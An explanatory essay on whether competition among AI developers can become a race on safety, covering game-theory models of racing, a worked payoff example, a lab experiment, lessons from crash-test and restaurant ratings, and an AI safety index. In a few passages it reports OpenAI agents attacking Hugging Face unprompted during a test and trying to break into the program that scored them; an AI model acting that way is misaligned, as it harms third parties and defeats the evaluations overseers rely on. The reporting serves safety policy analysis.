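# Turning the AI race into a race to get the technology right: what it would take

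## What would change if the AI race became a race to get it right

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete to release the most capable systems first, and politicians in Washington describe the contest as one between the United States and China. Critics of this "AI race" fear a race to the bottom, in which each company or country cuts back on safety because its rivals could save time or money by doing so. In a race to get it right, developers would instead gain customers, staff, investment or official favour by building systems that stay under human control and resist misuse, and would lose them by neglecting safety. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, used similar language in 2023, when he wrote in the *Financial Times*, in a passage reprinted by PYMNTS, that "the race to build AI responsibly" mattered even more than putting AI into products.

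The most developed version of the proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic set out "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". He calls the result a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, explains how it should work. Anthropic publishes safety techniques, which other companies can adopt, and analyses of risk, which help the public to oversee the industry. Hiring is another way to influence other companies. Many people joined, he says, because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and he asks each new hire to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" take an interest in it. Customers and the press sometimes put similar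 pressure on companies.

This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and when he describes the recruits, he doesn't name any practice or any rival that copied one. He concedes that a leading company does more to raise the others' standards but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. He flatly rejects the idea that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

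### Three contests and their prizes

People use the word "race" for at least three contests, and what coming first would win is different in each.

The companies compete for customers and capital. Those whose models are among the most capable, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were fighting for market dominance ahead of share listings that might raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. OpenAI has since postponed its listing beyond this year (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*), while Anthropic's shares were trading by late November (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

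A lead in AI may not last. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), observed that the developers' valuations and spending suit a market in which the winner takes most of the business, as Google did in search and Meta in social networking. Social networking worked that way because people had to be where their friends were. But a person can use Claude while everyone else uses ChatGPT, and switching is so far relatively easy. Pichai has similarly told TIME that Google was not the first company to build a search engine, a browser, an email service or online maps.

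States compete for power. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government said that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). Furman would separate the military benefits from the economic ones. In cybersecurity and military espionage, the second-best model may not work, so it matters a good deal where the best one is. The benefits to the wider economy depend on how people use the technology in their jobs, and most of them can manage with something well short of the best.

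People disagree about whether China is running the same race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real contest is among companies based mostly in the United States, and that the stronger forms of the US-China story circulate almost only in the West. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American alarm to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and describes how technology companies then used that alarm to fend off regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead. Some of the story's promoters may well have believed it, and officials have acted on it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also reproduces an account of private conversations with President Biden's senior staff, who weighed every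 move and every risk by whether it would keep China from getting there first. Chinese developers are not necessarily indifferent to safety. Thorbecke (2026) judges in *The AI arms race has a new front* that safety is becoming harder for them to treat as a minor concern.

The third contest is to reach a supposed finish line, a system that matches or surpasses people at nearly everything, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, in a more advanced form, superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies the central question as whether the winner could turn a technical lead into a decisive advantage, one that no rival could later overcome. The mechanism usually proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so that a small lead compounds. Officials who believed the winner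 would gain such an advantage might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the system rather than fall behind.

A race to AGI has no clear finish line. The moon landing, as Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race*, was a milestone everyone could see, whereas researchers have no agreed definition of AGI and could argue for years over whether someone had reached it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) went further and denied that a race to AGI was under way, though it granted that the rhetoric had moved in that direction and that some people seemed to believe there was one.

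### What the critics dispute

Law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson make the fullest case against viewing AI competition as a race. They argue that arms races between great powers have no finish line, because weapons spread. A lasting victory would require permanently disabling the rival, by conquest or the threat of annihilation, and few people who talk of winning the AI race have that in mind.

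They add that knowledge about AI spreads to competitors, so a leader who speeds up tends to speed up the others too. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI later overtook it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies also copy by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese developers, who used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

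Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead in AI has value at the margin. They also accept that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machinery have lasted for decades, because those technologies rest on factories and on skills that nobody can download. They allow that recursive self-improvement could make an AI lead durable if its returns were exponential, but they doubt this because returns diminish elsewhere in technology and because hardware and electric power impose limits. They were writing in May 2026. Amodei holds that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it does a growing share of the work of building the next generation. If he is right, durable leads from self-improvement have become less hypothetical, though some months of faster progress are still far from exponential returns.

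In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power. Some inventors got rich, and today every developed country has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where being two years behind means having a somewhat worse version.

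Alexander allows two exceptions. If someone learned how to align AI, making its goals match what people intend, it would be better for them to reach dangerous levels of capability before a developer who did not care about alignment. And if self-improvement took a system from ordinary to overwhelming power in days, whoever got there first really would have won something. But self-improvement that fast would leave no time to find and fix faults along the way, so the scenario that best justifies racing is also the one in which alignment matters most. Alexander objects to the inconsistency of people who dismiss alignment because AI is just another technology, then refuse any delay because the race is too important to lose.

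In a 2023 TIME article, Katja Grace, who had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers about the technology's risks, challenged the idea that racing is in each side's interest. In a classic arms race, both sides would be better off if both stopped, but a side that stops alone loses. With AI, she argued, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case rushing is a losing move even for a selfish player. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he would do it more carefully than someone else would.

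Developers' haste does not prove that haste is in their interest. But Grace's argument depends on facts that she lists without settling, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. A developer who thinks the danger is small will keep racing.

Of the three contests, the one between companies is the least vulnerable to this criticism. A temporary lead still moves share prices, and Furman notes that market value determines who becomes a millionaire or a billionaire. Grace likewise observed that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to the researchers and investors involved. A race to get it right would have to address the private stakes of those researchers and investors.

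### Competing on safety, or taking it out of competition

The AI race could become a race to get the technology right in two ways. In the first, which Amodei calls a race to the top, developers compete on safety. This works only if outsiders can see that one developer is safer than another and care enough to act on it. In the second, developers stop competing on safety because an agreement or law holds them all to the same minimum standard. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* argues that OpenAI may lose its technological lead if it spends six more months testing a model while Anthropic and Google carry on. OpenAI would not have to fear this if the same rules bound all three.

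Air travel shows the difference. Most passengers choose a flight by price and timetable, without considering which airline is likelier to crash. They can do so because every airline needs a licence from an aviation authority, which can also ground its aircraft. Licensed airlines still compete a little on safety. The website AirlineRatings ranked 320 airlines for 2026, and Dayanand, in *World's safest airlines in 2026 revealed*, reports that fewer than four points separated the first from the fourteenth. The Independent's *Five US airlines named ‘safest in the world’ in 2026 carrier ranking* quotes the site's chief executive as telling readers that claims of one top airline being significantly safer than another are "both sensationalist and false". But the ranking still gives airlines a reason to improve. AirlineRatings dropped Singapore Airlines after a serious turbulence incident, restored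 it a year later following reviews of the airline's safety and training operations, and now gives turbulence prevention more weight.

Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, would like AI to reach a similar state. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," he told Huamani and Chan.

Competition on safety and common standards can support each other, but they can also conflict. A company that hopes to profit from being safer must be visibly safer than its rivals, and a common standard narrows that gap. Competition needs no legislation, but it puts no pressure on a developer whose customers are indifferent to safety. A common standard reaches that developer if someone has the power to enforce it, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes how hard enforcement becomes beyond a single state's borders. Amodei wants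 both rivalry and legislation. Industry insiders who spoke to Mills (2026) for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* doubted that anyone could reconcile the race with safety.

Either route may also need pacing, or slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Rivals could compete on safety, or all obey the same rules, and still build systems faster than anyone learns to test them. Amodei came to this view partly because of AI self-improvement and partly because of an incident in July 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to.

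People disagree about what should slow down. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) would let development continue and hold back only the release of new models, much as governments let laboratories invent medicines freely but bar companies from selling them untested. The comparison is weaker for risks that arise before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and self-improvement also happens inside the company, so restricting releases would have stopped neither.

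### What the proposal requires

Three further terms recur in every version of the proposal. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and what it will do when it finds them. An *evaluation* tests a model by setting it tasks and recording what it can do, or whether it follows its instructions. In an *audit*, an outsider examines the developer's records, and perhaps questions its staff, to check whether the company ran the tests it claims to have run and acted on the results.

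A good evaluation score is not evidence that a company followed its framework, and a clean audit doesn't make a poor test reliable. Even a test run honestly can mislead if the AI being tested tampers with the scoring. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to break into the program that scored their performance.

Rivals compete on safety only under certain market conditions. Where those hold or governments can create them, turning the AI race into a race to get it right would still take:

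1. a measure of safety by which a customer or a regulator can compare developers;
2. public commitments that a developer keeps even when a rival pulls ahead;
3. outside checks on what developers claim about themselves;
4. customers, staff, insurers and investors who reward safety, or at least penalise its absence;
5. a way for competitors to share what they learn about safety;
6. a common minimum standard, for the developers whom no reward would move;
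7. agreement on pace, so that whoever slows down does not hand the lead to someone who will not.

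## When rivals cut safety and when they compete on it

Researchers have studied the AI race with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a Nash equilibrium, no one would gain by changing only their own choice. A race to the bottom on safety can be such an equilibrium, even when every developer would be better off if all were careful.

### A race in which safety earns nothing

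*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses its level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The first team to build the AI counts as the winner even if its AI causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

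A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That point rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it nearly always does if they hardly differ, and in that case the teams take almost no precautions in equilibrium.

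Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each of the n teams then chooses the same safety level s and wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. It rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as skill matters more to winning.

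Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
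| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Whether openness, where teams know everyone's capability, is safer than secrecy, where each knows only its own, depends on enmity (e) and on how much skill matters (µ). In the table, openness is safer at e = 0.5, but if µ is 2 and two teams are fully hostile, the risk is 42% with openness and 33% with secrecy.

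Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

In this model, the harmful information is about capability. A league table showing two developers almost level could push both to cut testing. The model leaves out information about safety, because nobody in it would pay more for a safer AI. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and sharing discoveries as remedies. They add that secrecy can get in the way of trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

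### Leaders, laggards and the option to wait

Real developers can also hold a system back until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, includes that choice in a model of two rival states. Each state's knowledge of a technology grows by chance each period, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version. The most powerful version a state can build is more likely than weaker ones to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At the highest level of knowledge the danger disappears, which gives both a reason to wait. In the model, both states would also rather lose the contest than suffer the disaster.

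Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is far behind does best to hold off, because it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners. A state that is moderately behind and hates to lose to its rival will deploy its technology before understanding it, and the leader may respond by deploying early too. If the laggard catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a safer version, so both states become more cautious. When enmity is low, the laggard instead waits while it is behind, and the danger rises as it catches up.

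This differs from the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model the leading team cuts precautions exactly when a rival is close. Teams in that model don't have the option of waiting for knowledge that would make the same capability safer. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a few more months of work would give a developer real understanding or only delay it.

Making a technology safer can also backfire, because rivals may respond by taking more risk. In one numerical case with fairly low enmity, Stafford and colleagues start with a technology whose most powerful version has a slightly more than 20% chance of causing a disaster each time someone deploys it. Both sides hold back. If research lowers that figure to just under 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. Further safety improvement then lowers that chance.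 Safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies, who may already be deploying the dangerous version. Lower enmity never increases the risk in their model.

### An example with buyers who pay for care

Neither model includes customers. The example below adds them, and all its numbers are invented.

Two equally able developers compete for a prize of 100, and each can be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A careful developer beats a hasty one 30% of the time. Disaster follows 2% of wins by careful developers and 20% of wins by hasty ones. A disaster wipes out the winner's prize, and each developer also loses 50.

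If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 98% chance of keeping what it wins, which is worth 49. Each also bears a 2% chance of losing 50, which costs 1 on average and leaves 48. The same arithmetic gives a developer's other payoffs:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 48 | 22.1 |
| Developer is hasty | 48.7 | 30 |

Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 30 each. If neither hurried, they would get 48 each, and the chance of disaster would be 2% instead of 20%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

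If buyers pay a careful winner a premium, m, on top of the prize, then being careful against a careful rival is worth 48 + 49m. This exceeds the 48.7 from being hasty once m passes about 1.4%. Against a hasty rival, being careful is worth 22.1 + 29.4m, which exceeds the 30 from being hasty once m passes about 27%. These two thresholds divide the possible premiums into three ranges.

When the premium is below 1.4%, a developer does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. Even if the two could watch each other, a promise to be careful would fail because each would gain by breaking it, so rules are needed. With no premium, a penalty of 0.7 that was sure to be imposed would remove the gain from being hasty when the rival is careful, and a penalty of 7.9 would make care the better choice in every case. If inspectors caught only half of the hasty developers, the penalties would have to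 double.

**At premiums between 1.4% and 27%**, each developer wants to be careful if the other is careful and hasty if the other is hasty. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one results depends on trust. At a premium of 5%, a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to be careful. That threshold drops to 54% at a premium of 10% and to 18% at 20%. Developers in this range need verification, meaning that someone else checks each developer's claims. A conditional commitment, a pledge that binds a developer only if its competitors act in a stated way, can work here if each side can see what the other does.

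**If the premium is above 27%**, each developer does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so they compete on safety without an agreement, provided that buyers can recognise care. If only half of the buyers can, those buyers must pay twice as much for the same effect, and the two thresholds rise to about 2.9% and 54%. If a hasty developer can pass for a careful one, it also collects the premium, and the incentive to be careful disappears. A race to the top therefore also requires checks on developers' care, more for the buyers' benefit than the rivals'.

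The thresholds depend heavily on how much faster a hasty developer is than a careful one. If a careful developer beat a hasty one 40% of the time instead of 30%, being careful would be worthwhile even without a premium. If it won only 20% of the time, the thresholds would be 16% and 95%, and few buyers are likely to pay nearly double for care. Faster testing therefore reduces the premium needed to make care worthwhile.

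### Whether people copy a rival's haste

In the middle range, developers ought to match how careful their rivals are. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2.

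Choosing Unsafe, the faster option, carried a risk only for the winner. A winner who chose it every time had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on their group. A winner who chose it half the time had half that chance.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but those two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. They added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and it differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, which is barely statistically significant. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

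In analyses that the researchers had not planned, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, depending on the statistical model. This fits the idea that haste spreads from rival to rival, but the effect was weaker in the preregistered model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

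The evidence on falling behind is weaker still and does not fully support the paper's title. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). In another version that left out the player's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, the effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

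Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that people would have been more careful without one. An Unsafe choice also never endangered the opponent, whereas an AI disaster might harm everybody. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits. The results still bear on the middle range, because if rivals do tend to match each other's last move, one visible lapse could undo a lot of restraint, and one visibly careful developer could encourage some.

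### What the incentive to race consists of

Developers hurry for several reasons, and a remedy may address only one of them. Gan (2026) tried to separate these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three developers during a "takeoff", the period between an AI that automates the engineering of machine learning and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which makes every later model less dangerous. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys all three businesses.

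Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. For a racing developer, the answer is 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger over the whole takeoff. That threshold has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because money that comes sooner is worth more.
- The "hazard externality" accounts for 0.5, because each of the three developers counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
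- The contest accounts for the remaining 7.5, because a head start takes the commercial prize away from rivals.

If one rule set the pace for all three rivals, only the 0.25 would be left, because none of them could gain on the others and the rule-maker would take the whole danger into account.

The racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. Removing the contest but leaving the externality gives 55 months and a 12% risk. By this measure the contest explains 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but it explains only 39% if the externality is removed first, because the two forces multiply each other's effects. Averaging the two orders gives 65%.

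These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the modelled developers would choose the 50% research share, and concedes that this largely fixes the contest's share of the threshold. With a starting risk of catastrophe of 25%, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk is below about 12%, adjusting the contest can no longer make the model reproduce the assumed race.

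The comparison of remedies may be more useful than the percentages. If only one developer slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds everyone. If all three developers raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they also race faster, so the risk falls only to 54%. Stafford and colleagues found a similar response, though in their model it could cancel the benefit entirely. For this reason, Gan expects little slowing from the voluntary White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which covers controls and audits but not speed.

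In Gan's model, full openness works just as well as a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. But actual releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign competitors. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the calculation excludes criminal misuse of the published findings.

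Openness looks good here because publishing findings removes the lead. It looks bad in *Racing to the Precipice*, where openness means publishing capability levels, which only shows everyone how large the lead is. Knowing those levels may still help rivals who are trying to keep an agreement. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), as Gan summarises it, studies two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. They can go on racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, presumably because neither firm can tell whether the other has kept to it.

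The number of developers also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the firms to put a larger share into speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though success has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor could help in some circumstances.

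Gan reaches a similar result in a model where each new developer brings its own computing power. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. These results favour having fewer developers if safety earns nothing. Where buyers do reward safety, mergers have a drawback that none of these models includes, because they can leave customers with no alternative to a careless developer.

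### What the models leave out

The largest omission in these models, which the worked example was meant to fill, is that a developer can win by being fast but never by being trusted. The models therefore explain why developers cut safety, but they can't show whether competing on it would work. In Gan's version, the contest is the strongest incentive for speed, and it rewards only early arrival. If customers made the prize depend partly on safety, the contest would also create some incentive against speed, but nobody has quantified that effect.

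They also assume that safety reduces speed or performance. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that the design that gives a weapon the greatest advantage can also be the safest in some respects. Similarly, an AI model that reliably follows instructions may be both safer and easier to sell. Where that is true, developers need no extra reward for safety.

The players in these models usually agree about how dangerous haste is, but real developers don't. Suppose a developer in the worked example believes that 5% of hasty wins lead to disaster, when the true figure is 20%. It would need a premium of 34% to stay careful against a careful rival, and 60% against a hasty one. A premium large enough to keep a worried developer careful may therefore be too small for an optimistic one, whereas a common minimum standard would bind both.

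Most of the harm from a catastrophe may fall on people other than the developers. Gan's common rule sets the pace that is best for the developers' own profits. It leaves out both that harm and what customers gain from faster progress. The best pace for the public could be even slower, or faster if the danger is small and the benefits are large.

Finally, in most of these models a disaster ends the game. Real races also produce smaller failures that people can learn from, such as the attack on Hugging Face that helped persuade Amodei of the need for pacing. Customers, regulators and developers can change their behavior after such an incident, and none of the equations includes that response.

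## Measuring safety so that developers can be compared

In the worked example above, a premium made care worthwhile only if buyers could tell careful developers from hasty ones. A customer can judge how well an AI model writes code after an afternoon's use. But the customer won't learn that way whether the developer looked for dangerous capabilities before release, or whether the model would break into another company's computers once in ten thousand tasks.

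The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. Developers competing for a safety score will likewise work on whatever raises it, so how much safer their systems become depends on how closely the score tracks actual harm.

### Four kinds of measure

| Measure | What it captures | How a developer can game it |
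|---|---|---|
| Expert grades of company practice | Policies, testing, governance and openness, including work that no test of a model would reveal | Publish better documents without changing what engineers do |
| Test scores | How one model behaves on set tasks | Train the model on similar tasks |
| Incident counts | Harm that has already happened | Look less hard for incidents, or keep quiet about them |
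| Safety cases | The reasons for thinking a system safe enough for a given use | Start from the conclusion and collect only the evidence that supports it |

Incident counts come closest to what people care about, but they are hard to compare fairly. A developer with ten times as many customers will probably have more incidents, so a fair comparison needs a rate, such as incidents per million tasks. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that doesn't.

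Counts are weakest as evidence about rare disasters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the flagship model it released in September, describes a test in which Astra redid the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. An automated monitor rated none of the results at the highest level of severity. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* trials produce no events, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which here is about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

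A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators require them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An AI developer might argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. This format works well for a regulator who must approve or reject one system, but less well for a customer comparing several, because separate arguments about different systems don't show which is safer.

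Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the key dangers.

### What crash tests achieved

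Carmakers have competed on published safety scores for longer than any other industry. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set up its New Car Assessment Program in 1978 and crash-tested the first cars the following year. The law already required cars to protect their occupants in a 30 mph crash into a barrier. The programme tested cars at 35 mph, which involves about 36% more energy, to show how far each model exceeded the legal minimum.

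At first the agency published readings from the crash dummies, which few buyers could interpret. It introduced star ratings for the 1994 model year. Five stars in the frontal test meant a 10% or lower chance of serious injury, four meant 11% to 20%, and one meant 46% or more. By the mid-2000s, more than 90% of the models tested had four or five stars in that test. This was partly a success, but it left the stars of little use for comparing models, and the agency made its tests harder for the 2011 model year.

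Buyers also couldn't use the frontal star rating to compare a small car with a large one, because driving into a fixed barrier resembles hitting a car of the same weight. Many buyers may have missed this.

Euro NCAP, a European crash-test programme backed by governments and motoring organisations, published its first results in February 1997. Of seven small cars, the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo did best with three stars out of four, and the Rover 100 got one. Manufacturers complained that the criteria were so severe that no car could earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 did that July. Euro NCAP later added a fifth star, first earned by the Renault Laguna in 2001, and has kept raising its requirements. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when Fiat was still selling much the same design.

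The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, found a different weakness. In the crash test it had run since 1995, 40% of the car's front struck a barrier, and by 2012 nearly all new cars did well. But in almost a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously hurt people in the front seats of well-rated cars, only a narrow strip at one corner took the impact, which missed the structures that manufacturers had built to absorb it.

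In 2012 the institute began crash-testing cars with a 25% overlap on the driver's side, at 40 mph. It rated two of the first 11 cars good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, though all were luxury or near-luxury models. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

That year the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all rated good on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have rated good, while three would have rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's. Some makers had strengthened only the side the institute tested. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and from 2018 a car needed a good or acceptable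 result there to win its top award.

Manufacturers had designed cars to do well on the test, but drivers still benefited. The institute has estimated that drivers of cars rated good in the driver-side test are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. For the older 40% test, it put the reduction in the risk of death in head-on crashes at 46%. AI ratings still lack a comparable record linking better scores to fewer deaths.

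### Restaurant grades and a result that did not hold

Published grades can raise scores without reducing harm. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display to customers. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) and found that inspection scores rose, restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. The study became a standard argument for public ratings.

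In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in illness, using more hospital data and adding illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so hospital admissions were unusually high and then fell. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent effect in other Southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading. The 20% fall therefore can't be credited to the grades.

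Their reanalysis doesn't overturn the findings that scores rose and customers responded to grades. But scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become reluctant to mark a restaurant just below an A. In an earlier study of several cities' grading systems, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. The remaining evidence shows that restaurants and customers respond to grades, but not that fewer people fell ill.

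### Grading AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on their safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index to create ["reputational pressure"](#) on them.

Its fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

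| Company | Overall (score) | December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
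| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
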